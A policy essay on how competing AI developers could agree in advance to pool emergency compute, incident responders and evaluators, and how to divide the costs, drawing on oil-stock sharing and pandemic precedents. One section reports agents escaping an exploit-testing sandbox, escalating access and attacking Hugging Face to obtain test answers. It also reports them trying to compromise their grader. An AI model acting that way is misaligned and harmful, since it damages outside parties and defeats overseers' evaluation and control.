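# Agreeing in advance how competing organisations share emergency compute and safety resources, and who pays

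## What would be pooled, by whom, and for which emergencies

Organisations that face rare but severe emergencies sometimes agree in advance to help one another. Each promises to keep something ready, such as oil in tanks or a trained crew, and to share some of it when another is in trouble. Governments of oil-importing countries have had such an agreement since 1974. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, compete fiercely. But one of them could some day face an emergency that it lacks the machines or staff to handle alone, and its rivals are the most likely to have what it needs.

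A *pool* is the set of resources that several organisations have agreed to make available to one another in an emergency. A *member* is an organisation that has signed the agreement and has duties and rights under it. The resources don't have to be kept in one place. Most of the time the pool exists only as commitments, and each member keeps using its own machines and employing its own people.

Every such agreement has to settle who gets what and who pays. A member's *claim* is the amount the other members agree it needs from the pool in an emergency. If the claims add up to more than the pool can supply, an *allocation rule* (a formula or procedure) divides what is available. The *standing cost* is the cost of keeping a reserve ready, whether or not anyone draws on it. The *use cost* is the lender's cost of supplying the resource in an emergency, including the income it gives up. A *cost-sharing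 rule* is the formula that divides either cost among the members. Negotiators will find it hard to settle allocation and payment separately, because a company that expects to lend more than it borrows can accept a generous allocation rule if the payment terms are good enough, but otherwise probably won't sign.

### Computing time, responders and evaluators

Unlike oil, computing time cannot be stored for later use. A member could hold a reserve by leaving chips idle, which wastes very expensive hardware, or by using them for work that it has promised to stop on request. The second option is cheaper, and it makes a compute reserve a right to interrupt someone else's work. How much harm an interruption does depends on the work. A training run, the long computation that produces a model, can stop at a saved checkpoint and resume later with little lost except time. Interrupting chips that are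 answering customers' requests is more disruptive, because the customers notice at once and may leave. Compute can be divided finely, so two borrowers can each have half of a block of chips, provided their software runs on the lender's make of chip.

Responders contain a breach, trace what happened and get systems running again. They work in teams, and a team of four split between two emergencies may be too small to be useful in either. Visiting responders have to learn the borrower's systems before they can help much, and the quality of their work drops after a week or two of long shifts. A promise of ten responders is therefore of little use unless it also covers how long they stay and who relieves them. The lender is also less protected while its best people are away.

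Evaluators such as METR, a well-known American nonprofit, test what a model can do and whether its safeguards work, but they need access to do this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. That would mean offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). An evaluator who has none of these when an emergency starts will spend the first days getting them.

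The company also has to trust evaluators not to pass its secrets to a competitor, and everyone else has to trust them not to go easy on the company. The best qualified evaluators may work for a rival, whose staff are the people the company least wants reading its files.

### The Hugging Face incident

*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was using a set of test problems named ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents (programs in which a model acts on its own over many steps) escaped their sandbox, the sealed test environment. Roughly 95 per cent ran an internal research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Hundreds attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site where AI developers store and share code. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised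 message board and tried to compromise the system that was grading them.

According to OpenAI's account, as relayed in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in a cache proxy, a server that keeps copies of downloads. They then gained higher access rights until they reached a machine with an internet connection. They targeted Hugging Face because it might have held solutions to the test problems.

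A pool could have supplied responders to both companies. OpenAI had to trace what its agents had done, and Hugging Face had to close the holes and find out what the agents had reached. But Hugging Face, the victim, is not a frontier developer, so an agreement confined to frontier developers would have given it no claim unless the members had also promised to help outsiders whom their models harm.

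Extra computing power looks less useful here. Holland & Knight report that OpenAI afterwards paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), slowed its wider development and stopped work on its next model, Astra. A company that has stopped training has chips to spare. OpenAI was more likely short of people who could read through the record of 1,200 agents' actions, though AI models can do some of that reading. A developer might need emergency computing power if it lost a data centre, or if it found a dangerous fault in a model that millions already use and had to retrain and retest it within days.

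The number of members an emergency strikes matters just as much. If it strikes one, the others have resources to spare, the pool can often meet the claim in full, and members argue about whose work stops and at what price. If it strikes all of them together, as a flaw in software that every developer runs might, pooling can only move existing machines or people to where they do more good, and every member has a reason to keep its own. Insurers face the same problem with floods, when many customers claim at once.

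The July incident began inside one company and spread beyond it. By the end of September, Anthropic, Google and Meta had also disclosed incidents, and Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) cites Axios reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI alone were investigating tens of thousands. If these companies had signed a pooling agreement that spring, each might have been asking for investigators when the others could least spare them.

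### What AI companies have agreed so far

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a statement asking the US government to back an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that tools to coordinate across the frontier did not yet exist. On 12 September Amodei published a three-step plan: embedded evaluators at each company, then common safety standards and limits on speed among developers in democratic countries, then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, backed the call the same day. All three steps concern oversight and speed. Slower development might make emergencies rarer, but it would not provide a reserve of compute or safety resources for handling them.

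Embedded evaluators are the furthest along. Anthropic committed to them at once, Altman said OpenAI would follow, and by November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with them. It is less clear who pays. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative that is hostile to the whole plan, puts Anthropic's payments to the consultancy Accenture for such work at $1 billion over five years. It adds that METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident, claims to take no money from AI companies. Even if the Accenture figure is right, it covers only what one company pays for its own evaluator and doesn't show how several would split the bill for a shared one.

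The most formal document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general). Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out its four layers:

- internal controls on models during training and deployment;
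- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

Every layer operates within a single company. The only joint duty is to meet regularly about standards and best practices. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it sets no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors. The list of signatories also has gaps that would weaken a pool. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Both companies rent out computing power on an enormous scale.

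A less public arrangement comes closer to sharing. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). He gave no details of the work, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026).

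The other arrangement is a contract under which OpenAI and Anthropic would test each other's models, first reported in The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a Korean summary of that report, places the talks early in 2026 and says it is unclear whether the companies concluded the deal before the July incident. They had run a similar exchange in the summer of 2025. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, treats the negotiation as still going on but lists the same main terms: each company would get access to the other's commercially available models, and neither would keep the other's data. Rai lists no payment, which may be because the deal is a swap in which each side gives roughly what it gets. Such swaps work badly in an emergency, when one side needs a great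 deal and has little to offer.

Neither the clauses of the Accord that the press has quoted nor the reported terms of the testing contract include a rule for allocating resources or sharing costs. Lehane disclosed too little about the three-company cooperation for outsiders to rule out a private pact to pool resources. The closest public document is an open letter of August 2026 on AI-powered cyberattacks, which more than 100 organisations signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories asked frontier developers for "significant funding, training, and hands-on support" but named no amounts, according to The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026).

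### The International Energy Agency

Oil-importing governments worked out such rules when they founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, after the 1973 oil crisis had left them scrambling for supplies. The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* describes how the system works now. Each member country must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net imports. This is a *reserve obligation*, the amount of a resource that a member must be able to supply at a stated notice. Net imports are its *baseline*, the past level of use or capacity from which shares and duties are calculated. Net exporters such as Canada and Norway have no stockholding obligation. The agreement also needs a *trigger*, which is the condition that puts the emergency rules into effect, together with the procedure for finding that it is met. The IEA's staff estimate how much supply the world has lost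 and how much spare stock and production capacity remains, and the members then consult, usually within a couple of days, on whether to act together. If they do, each contributes in proportion to its share of the members' total oil consumption, rather than its imports. The members have acted together six times, most recently and on the largest scale in March 2026, after conflict in the Middle East disrupted supplies. In these actions the extra oil goes to the market, where buyers bid for it, whereas AI developers lending responders would have to decide which company receives them.

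### Companies A, B and C

This example shows the arithmetic for three imaginary companies, A (small), B (medium-sized) and C (large). All figures are illustrative, and a "unit" of computing capacity is any fixed block of chips. Each company must reserve 10 per cent of the capacity it normally runs.

| Illustrative figures | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity in normal use (units) | 100 | 300 | 600 | 1,000 |
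| Capacity it must free on request (units) | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
| Responders it can send | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |

Suppose only A has an emergency, and it claims 40 units. A frees its own 10 and needs 30 more. If B and C supply these in proportion to their reserves, B gives 10 and C gives 20. The three still have to settle how much A owes B and C for the work they interrupted.

Now suppose the emergency strikes all three companies, and A claims 40 units, B 50 and C 60. The claims total 150 units, but the pool holds only 100. Dividing the pool by company size would give A 10 units, B 30 and C 60, which is exactly what each put in. C would get its whole claim and A only a quarter of its own, and none of the three would be better off than if they had not signed.

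If a working team needs four responders and company A is in trouble, the ten responders from B and C make two full teams, with two people left over. Those two are useful only if they join A's own two responders.

The companies also differ in what they stand to gain. A puts 10 units into the compute pool and can draw up to 90 more from the others. C puts in 60 and can draw at most 40 more. If each company pays to keep its own reserve ready, and the cost per unit is the same for all, C pays 60 per cent of the total but can draw the least outside help.

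## Why settle the rules before an emergency

Companies A, B and C have two reasons to agree terms before an emergency. Some bargains are possible only while none of them knows who will need help, and others become much worse for the company in trouble once the emergency has begun. The companies could instead wait until one of them needs help and negotiate then. They would avoid negotiating over an emergency that may never come, and could fit the terms to one that did.

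### The veil of uncertainty

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued in *The Reason of Rules* (1985) that people can agree on rules more easily than on outcomes. A rule that will apply for many years, to cases nobody can foresee, will sometimes help and sometimes hurt any given person. Someone who can't tell which will happen more often has reason to prefer a rule that treats everybody tolerably. The longer the rule lasts and the more kinds of case it covers, the harder it is to tell. Brennan and Buchanan called this the *veil of uncertainty*. It differs from John Rawls's better-known veil of ignorance, in which people only imagine that they don't know their own place in society, because the uncertainty is real.

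Suppose an emergency will hit exactly one of the three companies next year, and each is equally likely to be hit. (All figures here are illustrative.) The company that is hit loses 90 if it gets no help and nothing if both of the others help, while each helper loses 10 by interrupting its own work. Without an agreement, each company's expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) is a third of 90, or 30. If all three promise to help one another free of charge, a company loses nothing when it is hit and 10 when another company is hit, so its expected loss is two-thirds of 10, or about 6.7.

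All three companies would sign that agreement before an emergency. The day after one, the two companies that escaped would not, because they would each be giving up 10 and getting nothing in return except perhaps goodwill. The agreement is insurance, in which each company accepts a small, likely loss to avoid a large, unlikely one, so they need to sign it before they know which of them will be hit.

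Now suppose the companies know that the risks are unequal: 60 per cent for A, 30 per cent for B and 10 per cent for C.

| Illustrative figures | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the emergency hits it | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Expected loss with no agreement | 54 | 27 | 9 | 90 |
| Expected loss if help is free | 4 | 7 | 9 | 20 |
| Expected loss if the company in trouble repays its helpers' costs | 12 | 6 | 2 | 20 |

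C expects to lose 9 whether it joins or not, so it has no reason to join unless someone pays it. In general, free mutual help benefits a member only when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, where *p* is that member's chance of being hit, *L* is the loss without help and *c* is the cost to each helper. That means *p* has to exceed *c*/(*L* + *c*), which here is 10/100, the same as C's risk.

The agreement cuts the total expected loss from 90 to 20, which leaves plenty to compensate C. A alone gains 50, so it could easily pay C a yearly fee of 5. But to set a fee, the companies would have to agree on how risky each of them is, and A would have every reason to understate its own risk to lower its bill. Repaying the helpers' costs avoids this argument because nobody has to estimate A's risk. As the table's last line shows, all three companies then do better than they would alone.

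### Bargaining with a company in trouble

Without an agreement, A has to buy its help after the emergency starts. The help costs B and C 20 between them and is worth 90 to A, so any price from 20 to 90 leaves nobody worse off than with no deal. The price within that range depends on who can most easily walk away, and A can't. Economists use the term *hold-up* for one side using the other's lack of alternatives to take most of the gain from a deal. The bargaining may also fail outright, because A needs both helpers. If B and C each insist on 50, A would have to pay 100, which is more than the help is worth.

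When the companies face equal risks, even the highest price leaves a company's average loss unchanged at about 6.7, because the others receive whatever one company overpays. A company pays 90 a third of the time, and the rest of the time it receives 45 and bears a cost of 10. But this means it now loses 90 in the bad case and makes 35 in the good one. The loss of 90 is what it wanted protection from, and a small company might not survive it.

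A competitor may also want something other than money, such as a look at A's unreleased model or a promise to delay a product. It may prefer not to make a deal if it expects to gain A's customers when A fails.

This haggling takes time, and the delay mostly hurts the company in trouble. If A's loss of 90 builds up evenly over nine days, three days of negotiation cost it 30, more than the helpers' whole cost. B and C lose nothing by waiting, which further strengthens their bargaining position. Computer emergencies can also move faster than any negotiation. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which locked victims' files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. By that evening an independent researcher had stopped its spread by buying a domain name,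 probably before two companies' lawyers could have exchanged a first draft of an agreement.

### The scramble for oil, 1973–74

The oil crisis that led to the founding of the IEA is the standard example of what happens when nobody has settled the rules. Richard Scott, the IEA's chief legal counsel for many years, describes it in a history the agency commissioned. From October 1973, Arab producers cut output from about 20.8 million barrels a day to about 15.8 million and embargoed the United States, the Netherlands and several other countries. The benchmark price rose from $2.59 a barrel to $11.65 by 1 January 1974.

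The importing countries competed for what was left. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, described a "frantic scramble" for assured supplies in *Status Of U.S. Participation In The International Energy Agency's Emergency Sharing System* (1985), and concluded that the scramble drove up prices and strained ties between allies. In a passage quoted in the second volume of the IEA history, Ulf Lantzke, the agency's first executive director, remembered the industrial countries reacting in "almost total disarray", with governments close to panic as they tried to secure preferential treatment.

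Yet the European countries did have rules, because in 1972 the OECD, the organisation of industrial market economies, had adopted a scheme for sharing oil among its European members. Ships and aircraft would get all the fuel they needed. Nine-tenths of the remaining oil would go to countries automatically, in proportion to their normal consumption, and a committee would distribute the last tenth to countries in serious economic difficulty. The allocation rule was workable, but putting it into effect required a unanimous decision of the OECD's governing council, and Scott records that nobody officially proposed using it. Lantzke thought the main reason was that governments lacked information, though they also trusted the market to adjust and may have feared offending the exporters.

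In the end, the oil companies themselves divided the oil they had among their affiliates and customers, roughly in proportion to past or forecast consumption. They faced political criticism for it from both producing and consuming countries.

Governments had foreseen the danger. In April 1973 James Akins, a US State Department official, wrote about American discussions of an international authority that would prevent cutthroat competition in a shortage. That summer the OECD held talks on extending the European scheme to the United States and Canada, but the crisis began before they were finished. Serious negotiations on a replacement began in February 1974 and produced the IEA's founding agreement in November, which was quick for a treaty but too late to help in the crisis that had prompted it.

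It is hard to say how much harm the scramble itself did. A cut of five million barrels a day would have raised prices however the importers behaved. GAO cites an estimate that the embargo reduced American output by more than $300 billion over three years, in 1983 dollars, but that covers the whole episode. Having an agreement did not solve the problem either. The IEA had existed for more than four years by the second oil crisis, in 1979, yet the economists Douglas Bohi and Michael Toman, writing in the magazine Resources in the mid-1980s, judged that the main importers failed to cooperate effectively in both crises of the 1970s. The 1972 scheme is the more useful lesson for anyone drafting a pool agreement. It set out who would get what, but left the decision to use the rule until the emergency, when every government had a veto and its own reasons to hesitate.

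### Off-the-shelf agreements for an AI crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues, in a paper published by the London policy institute Chatham House, apply similar reasoning to AI. They argue that rivalry between the United States and China, along with weak international institutions, makes a binding agreement on AI nearly impossible at present. A serious crisis could briefly change that, so they say governments should have "off-the-shelf" agreements ready rather than start drafting when the chance comes.

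The paper sets three conditions for such a draft. Governments must settle its core in advance, including its scope, main obligations and wording. The rest should be modular, so that they can pick the parts that fit the crisis and amend them later. Governments should also rely on existing enforcement bodies where possible. A resource pool could follow the same plan, with a fixed core on membership and duties and separate modules for, say, a stolen model and a lost data centre.

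The paper's main precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases. American negotiators had a full draft ready years before other governments were willing to accept it, and agreement came relatively quickly once they were. The example is encouraging, but hydrofluorocarbons were a slow-moving problem, so the draft was never tested in an emergency.

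Wilkinson and colleagues also concede that lasting international rules have rarely come from foresight alone. It took the Chernobyl disaster to produce agreement on nuclear safety norms, and the 2008 crash to produce the Basel III rules for banks. They think governments cooperated in 2008 partly because the crash hit every major economy at once and gave them all the same interest in stopping it. This is awkward for a shared pool, because companies may be most willing to agree when all of them are in trouble, which is when they have least to lend one another. The paper also grants that political will at the time determines whether anyone uses a prepared draft.

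Chatham House's advice on costs is the least suited to a pool. It would postpone hard questions, including burden-sharing, until governments approve the agreement and bring it into force, so that drafting can start. That may be sensible for a general treaty on AI. But if a pool's members leave the division of costs open, a lender can exploit that, and C won't join until it knows how costs will be divided.

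### Rules that do not fit the event

People who write rules before an emergency have to guess what it will look like, and they usually assume it will resemble the last one. The IEA's founders had the 1973 embargo in mind when they built a system for sharing oil after a large cut in supply. A decade later, Bohi and Toman argued in Resources that changes in the market had made much of the system obsolete. Buyers could now turn to a bigger market for immediate delivery or hedge with futures contracts, so a targeted embargo was less dangerous than a short, sharp rise in price. Bohi and Toman also thought the old plan was harmful because its existence seemed to block attempts to agree on a better one.

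IEA members had become wary of advance promises. Their sharing system covered only losses of 7 per cent of supply or more. GAO reports that, for smaller disruptions, they agreed on a process for deciding what to do but declined to commit to particular actions, because the right action would depend on the circumstances. Their reluctance deserves some weight because these governments had ten years' experience of this kind of agreement.

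AI changes faster than the oil market did. If developers had designed a pool in 2025 around the loss of a data centre, it would have been little help to OpenAI in July 2026, when the company had spare chips but probably too few investigators. Baselines can also become outdated, since a company's share of the industry's computing power can change a great deal within a year.

### Weaker precautions

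A company that can count on help has less reason to avoid needing it. Economists call this *moral hazard*, and the problem is severe in the worked example. When help is free, the company in trouble loses nothing while its helpers lose 10 each, so a company loses less by having an emergency than by helping another company through one.

Suppose a security measure would lower A's chance of an emergency by ten percentage points without raising anyone else's. With no agreement, the measure is worth 9 to A, a tenth of the 90 an emergency would cost it. If help is free, the measure is worth nothing to A, so A won't pay anything for it, even though it would save B and C 2 between them. If A has to repay its helpers, the measure is worth 2 to A. That is much less than 9, but it equals the three companies' combined saving, because an emergency costs them only 20 in total when help is available.

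So repayment deals with the problem for the members, but it doesn't protect anyone else. Hugging Face would have gained from better precautions at OpenAI in July 2026, but the members' calculation leaves out its losses. The calculation also assumes that the help works. In an emergency that hits every member at once, no help may be available, and a company that saved money on its own security will then pay the full 90.

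The evidence from oil is mixed on whether countries rely on each other's reserves instead of building their own. Writing in Resources, Bohi and Toman worried that other IEA members, especially the smaller ones, would rely on the large American reserve. Donald Hodel, then the US energy secretary, complained that releasing American oil while allies kept theirs would amount to making them "a partial gift". GAO found that several members had been below the required 90 days of stocks for two years or longer. But most held more than 90 days, and five regularly held more than 150, which suggests they did not intend to depend on others. A duty to hold a minimum reserve limits the temptation to rely on other members' stocks, provided someone checks that members comply.

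### Members who already know where they stand

Brennan and Buchanan's argument depends on real uncertainty about who will benefit from the rules, and often there isn't much. A company with twice as many chips as its rivals can be fairly sure it will lend computing power more often than it borrows. It will press for rules that favour lenders, so negotiating years ahead may be as hard as negotiating during the emergency.

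The Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025, is a good test of settling rules in advance. The World Health Organization (WHO) describes it as a legally binding instrument. WHO members negotiated it after one pandemic and before the next, much as Brennan and Buchanan would advise, but they all know which countries make vaccines and which would have to wait for them.

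The bargain is that countries that detect a dangerous pathogen share samples and genetic data quickly, and in return get access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that others develop from them. According to Gazeta News' *Pandemias* (2026), in a pandemic participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of their production as it is made, and the WHO would distribute it based on risk and need. At least 10 per cent would be donated and the rest sold at affordable prices, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), from a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement.

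The governments agreed on those figures but left the mechanism to an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing", to be negotiated after they had adopted the main text. Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026, and as of late 2026 the annex is unfinished. They held eight rounds of talks between July 2025 and September 2026. The ninth ended on 13 November without a final text, though Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) quotes one of the chairs on "significant progress". Three more rounds are due between January and March, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the new target as the Assembly of May 2027. Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is done.

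The two sides have split much as the objection predicts. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly every regional bloc that spoke at the September round wanted standard, legally binding contracts with drug companies. The European Union, home to several large manufacturers, opposes them, and its chief negotiator has criticised the "transactional approach". The developing countries argue for settling terms early. Guyana, speaking for several Caribbean states, said that sharing must not depend on improvised negotiations at the moment of greatest need. Indonesia said that what countries receive for their pathogens should be as clear, and as firmly agreed beforehand, as the terms on which they share them.

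Calm conditions also remove the pressure to finish. The September round of WHO negotiations ended with no consensus even on the meaning of "pathogen with pandemic potential", according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an account from the advocacy group Third World Network. A few delegations told the group that they saw no reason to rush, given the stakes.

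The objection is serious, and the pandemic talks also count against leaving burden-sharing until later. The governments put off the most contentious part of the bargain, which has now held up everything else for a year and a half. But parties that know their positions can sometimes agree. The sixteen founding members of the IEA knew in 1974 how much oil each imported, and they still reached a deal in nine months. They had just been through a crisis, and most could expect to need help some day. Countries with large vaccine industries are closer to company C in the example because they expect to give more than they get, and they haven't accepted the terms on offer.

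AI developers probably fall somewhere in between. The biggest owners of chips can guess that they would lend computing power, but it is much harder to guess who will need investigators, since four of the leading developers disclosed incidents in 2026. Each company would therefore be less sure of being a net lender under an agreement that covered both chips and investigators for several years than under one that covered only chips. That should make the wider agreement easier to sign, even though there is more to negotiate.

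### Rules that members may vary

Members can write the rules as *defaults*, which apply in an emergency unless the members concerned agree on something else. This gives them many of the benefits of early rules without binding them to a bad guess.

Suppose the three companies have agreed that whichever is in trouble will get responders from the other two and repay their costs of 20. The emergency hits A, but A would rather have B's evaluators than B's responders. The change is worth 15 to A and costs B an extra 5 (again, illustrative figures). They can settle on any extra payment between 5 and 15, and B may well push for the top of that range. It can't push further, because if the talks fail, A still gets the responders at the agreed price. Without this default agreement, A would be bargaining with 90 at stake. The default also saves time, since B's responders can start work while the two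 companies discuss the change.

Europe's 1972 oil scheme required every government to agree before sharing could start, whereas under a default, sharing starts and it takes agreement to depart from it. The IEA's founders moved some way towards a default by letting the agency's staff make the finding that starts the sharing, with no prior political vote. After the disruption of 1979–81, the agency added a more flexible set of joint measures for cases that the original plan did not fit, and its response to the Gulf crisis of 1990–91 was essentially of that kind, according to the IEA history.

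A default answers the complaint about ill-fitting rules well but the other two poorly. It doesn't strengthen a company's incentive to take precautions, which depends on what the company would pay for help. It also gives a company no reason to join if the default terms leave it no better off. If the default were free help, C would still gain nothing by joining and would stay out unless the others paid it.

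A default also protects A only if B honours it. If B can stall for three days, A may agree to pay far more than the default price to get help sooner, and the two will record the result as a voluntary change. To guard against this, the members could allow changes to the kind of help at any time but have an arbitrator set any extra payment after the emergency.

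## Specifying what each member must keep ready

Good default terms help company A only if B and C have what they promised to lend. In the running example, each company must free 10 per cent of its normal computing capacity on request. B could meet this requirement with obsolete chips, chips spread over five sites, or chips that take three weeks to release. Members can rely on a reserve obligation only if an outsider can check compliance before an emergency. Oil-importing governments had this problem when they tried to count their stocks.

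### What counted as a day of oil

A country expresses its stocks in days by dividing the oil it holds by its average daily net imports. Deciding which oil to count is harder. According to GAO's *Unresolved Issues Remain Concerning U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency* (1981), IEA members could count oil in refinery tanks, pipelines, barges and tankers in port, oil at the bottom of storage tanks, and the working stocks of the oil industry and large consumers. Much of this oil could not serve as a reserve, because a pipeline has to be full to deliver anything and a refinery stops when its tanks run dry.

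The United States reported 153 days of oil reserves in 1976, far more than the 90 days that became compulsory in 1980, but the National Petroleum Council, an advisory body, concluded that only 23 of those days were "pure reserves". Oil companies told GAO that they had set nothing aside for the IEA's purposes.

IEA officials told GAO that the broad definition was a political compromise. Some governments had resisted a stricter one because it would have required them to pay for public reserves or make their oil companies pay. AI developers will be tempted to choose a broad definition for the same reason. If it covers every chip a company owns, including those it could never realistically switch off, every company can comply at no cost.

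In November 1979, the US Department of Energy estimated that companies could draw down about 125 million barrels of private oil stocks in an emergency. But its officials told GAO that the department had no power over how companies used those stocks, and that some companies might add to them instead. An obligation to keep reserves therefore has to state the amount and name someone who can order its release.

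The IEA's supply data were also poor. Between March 1979 and April 1980, forecasts of available oil were too high by 4.2 per cent on average and by 9.5 per cent at worst. Those are large errors for a sharing system that applied to losses of 7 per cent or more.

IEA members may still count commercial stocks towards their 90 days. They may also count oil stored abroad if the two governments have agreed to guarantee access in a crisis. Some of the rules are tighter than the ones GAO criticised. A government that requires companies to hold stocks also decides when they may use them. The agency now lists the United States among the countries that rely on government-owned stocks, which are held only for emergencies. Members in the European Union must keep at least a third of their stocks as specified refined products, because crude oil is little help to a country whose refineries are flooded. Other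 members review each country's arrangements every five years. Five years may be a reasonable interval for oil, but it is probably too long for compute, because few of the chips a developer reserved five years ago would be much use today.

### Writing the obligation for computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI made an early and ambiguous promise about compute, saying it would devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured to date, over the next four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. Suppose it had secured 100 units at that point and 400 two years later. Taken literally, the pledge covered 20 units, but someone who overlooked "to date" would have expected 80 by then. "Over the next four years" could mean 20 units running throughout, or a fixed total of computing that would keep only five units running for that long. "Secured" might include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received.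 OpenAI did not say how much compute it had secured, so outsiders could not have checked the pledge under any of these readings.

Legislators have had similar trouble with some recent laws that apply only to models whose development cost or compute exceeds a threshold. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier argue that technical ambiguities in the counting leave loopholes, and they propose seven principles for closing them. One aim is to avoid discouraging companies from reducing risk. This matters for a pool too, because if the baseline includes compute used for safety research, a company that does more of that research must keep a bigger reserve for its rivals.

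An obligation needs at least six terms to be hard for a member to evade. The wording here is illustrative, and B's 30 units come from the running example.

| Term | Possible wording for company B | What B could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type | A named model of chip, or one that passes an agreed speed test | Offer old chips with too little memory for A's model |
| Number | 30 units, installed and working | Count chips on order or under repair |
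| Network | All on one site, with links fast enough for a single training run | Offer 30 scattered units that cannot train a large model together |
| Security level | B's staff cannot read A's data or model | Offer machines that A dares not use |
| Notice | 10 units within 4 hours and the rest within 48 | Deliver after the emergency is over |
| Duration | Up to 30 days | Take the chips back halfway through a repair |

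The terms affect one another. Machines that meet a high security standard take longer to hand over, because B has to clear its own data off them and A has to check that nobody else can see what it runs on them. B might free 10 scattered units within an hour but need two days to empty one large site. Members could therefore define several classes of reserve instead of one. A small, quick class would keep a service running after a data centre fails, and a large, slower one would let a company retrain a faulty model.

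The percentage also has to be converted into a number of units, and somebody has to keep that number up to date. If B doubles its capacity from 300 units to 600 but the agreement still uses last year's baseline, B owes only 30 units, which is now 5 per cent of its capacity instead of 10. An inspector can check the type and number of chips against an inventory, and test the network by running a standard job on it. The only sure way to check that a member can meet the notice period is to request the chips and time how long the member takes to provide them.

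### Computing reserves in the United States

In March 2020 a group of institutions began pooling computing power for coronavirus research as the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, with almost no terms agreed beforehand. *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) describes how the consortium worked. It was published by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government. By October 2021 the consortium had 43 members from government, universities, nonprofits and industry in many countries, with a combined computing speed of more than 600 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations per second).

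Researchers applied through a common portal. The consortium reviewed their proposals, matched the successful ones to suitable machines and helped the researchers get started. It had a working procedure within a week, largely because it borrowed the existing proposal-review systems of the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research. It reviewed more than 180 proposals and supported more than 100 projects.

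Much of the burden fell on people outside the projects. The members lent machines they had already paid for, so research on other subjects had to wait, and nobody had decided in advance whose work would stop. The staff who ran the machines also took on a lot of extra work. The council worried that the research delays could harm the country's long-term competitiveness.

The consortium had no formal agreements between its members, so it could support only research that scientists would publish openly. This shut out much private work on treatments and patient care. The same restriction would make a pool shared by AI developers almost useless, because a company in trouble would probably want to run an unreleased model on a rival's machines. A pool can start on goodwill, as the consortium did, but its members need to negotiate the security terms beforehand.

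The council drew up a blueprint for a permanent version, the National Strategic Computing Reserve. It compared the idea to the US merchant marine, the civilian ships and sailors that can assist the armed forces in wartime. Companies, universities and government laboratories would sign agreements in advance, and a small programme office would recruit them, run exercises and handle requests. The council suggested paying for some additional capacity at computing centres that already depend on federal money. A centre could use this capacity for its normal work, but in an emergency it would have to hand over a much larger fraction of the whole system, along with staff to support it.

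The council put the extra capacity at 20 per cent, citing agencies' experience with similar schemes. A centre with 100 units would therefore receive 20 more (again, illustrative figures), which would provide 240 unit-months of computing a year, where a unit-month is one unit running for a month. If an emergency took half of the centre's 120 units for three months, it would lose 180 unit-months. The centre would still have more computing over the year than it had before, provided that such emergencies came no more than once a year, but its users would have to wait during those three months.

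Most of the money would go on machines for extra capacity, which would cost 20 per cent of what an agency spends on computing. The council estimated $2 million a year for the office and another $2 million for software to link the members' systems.

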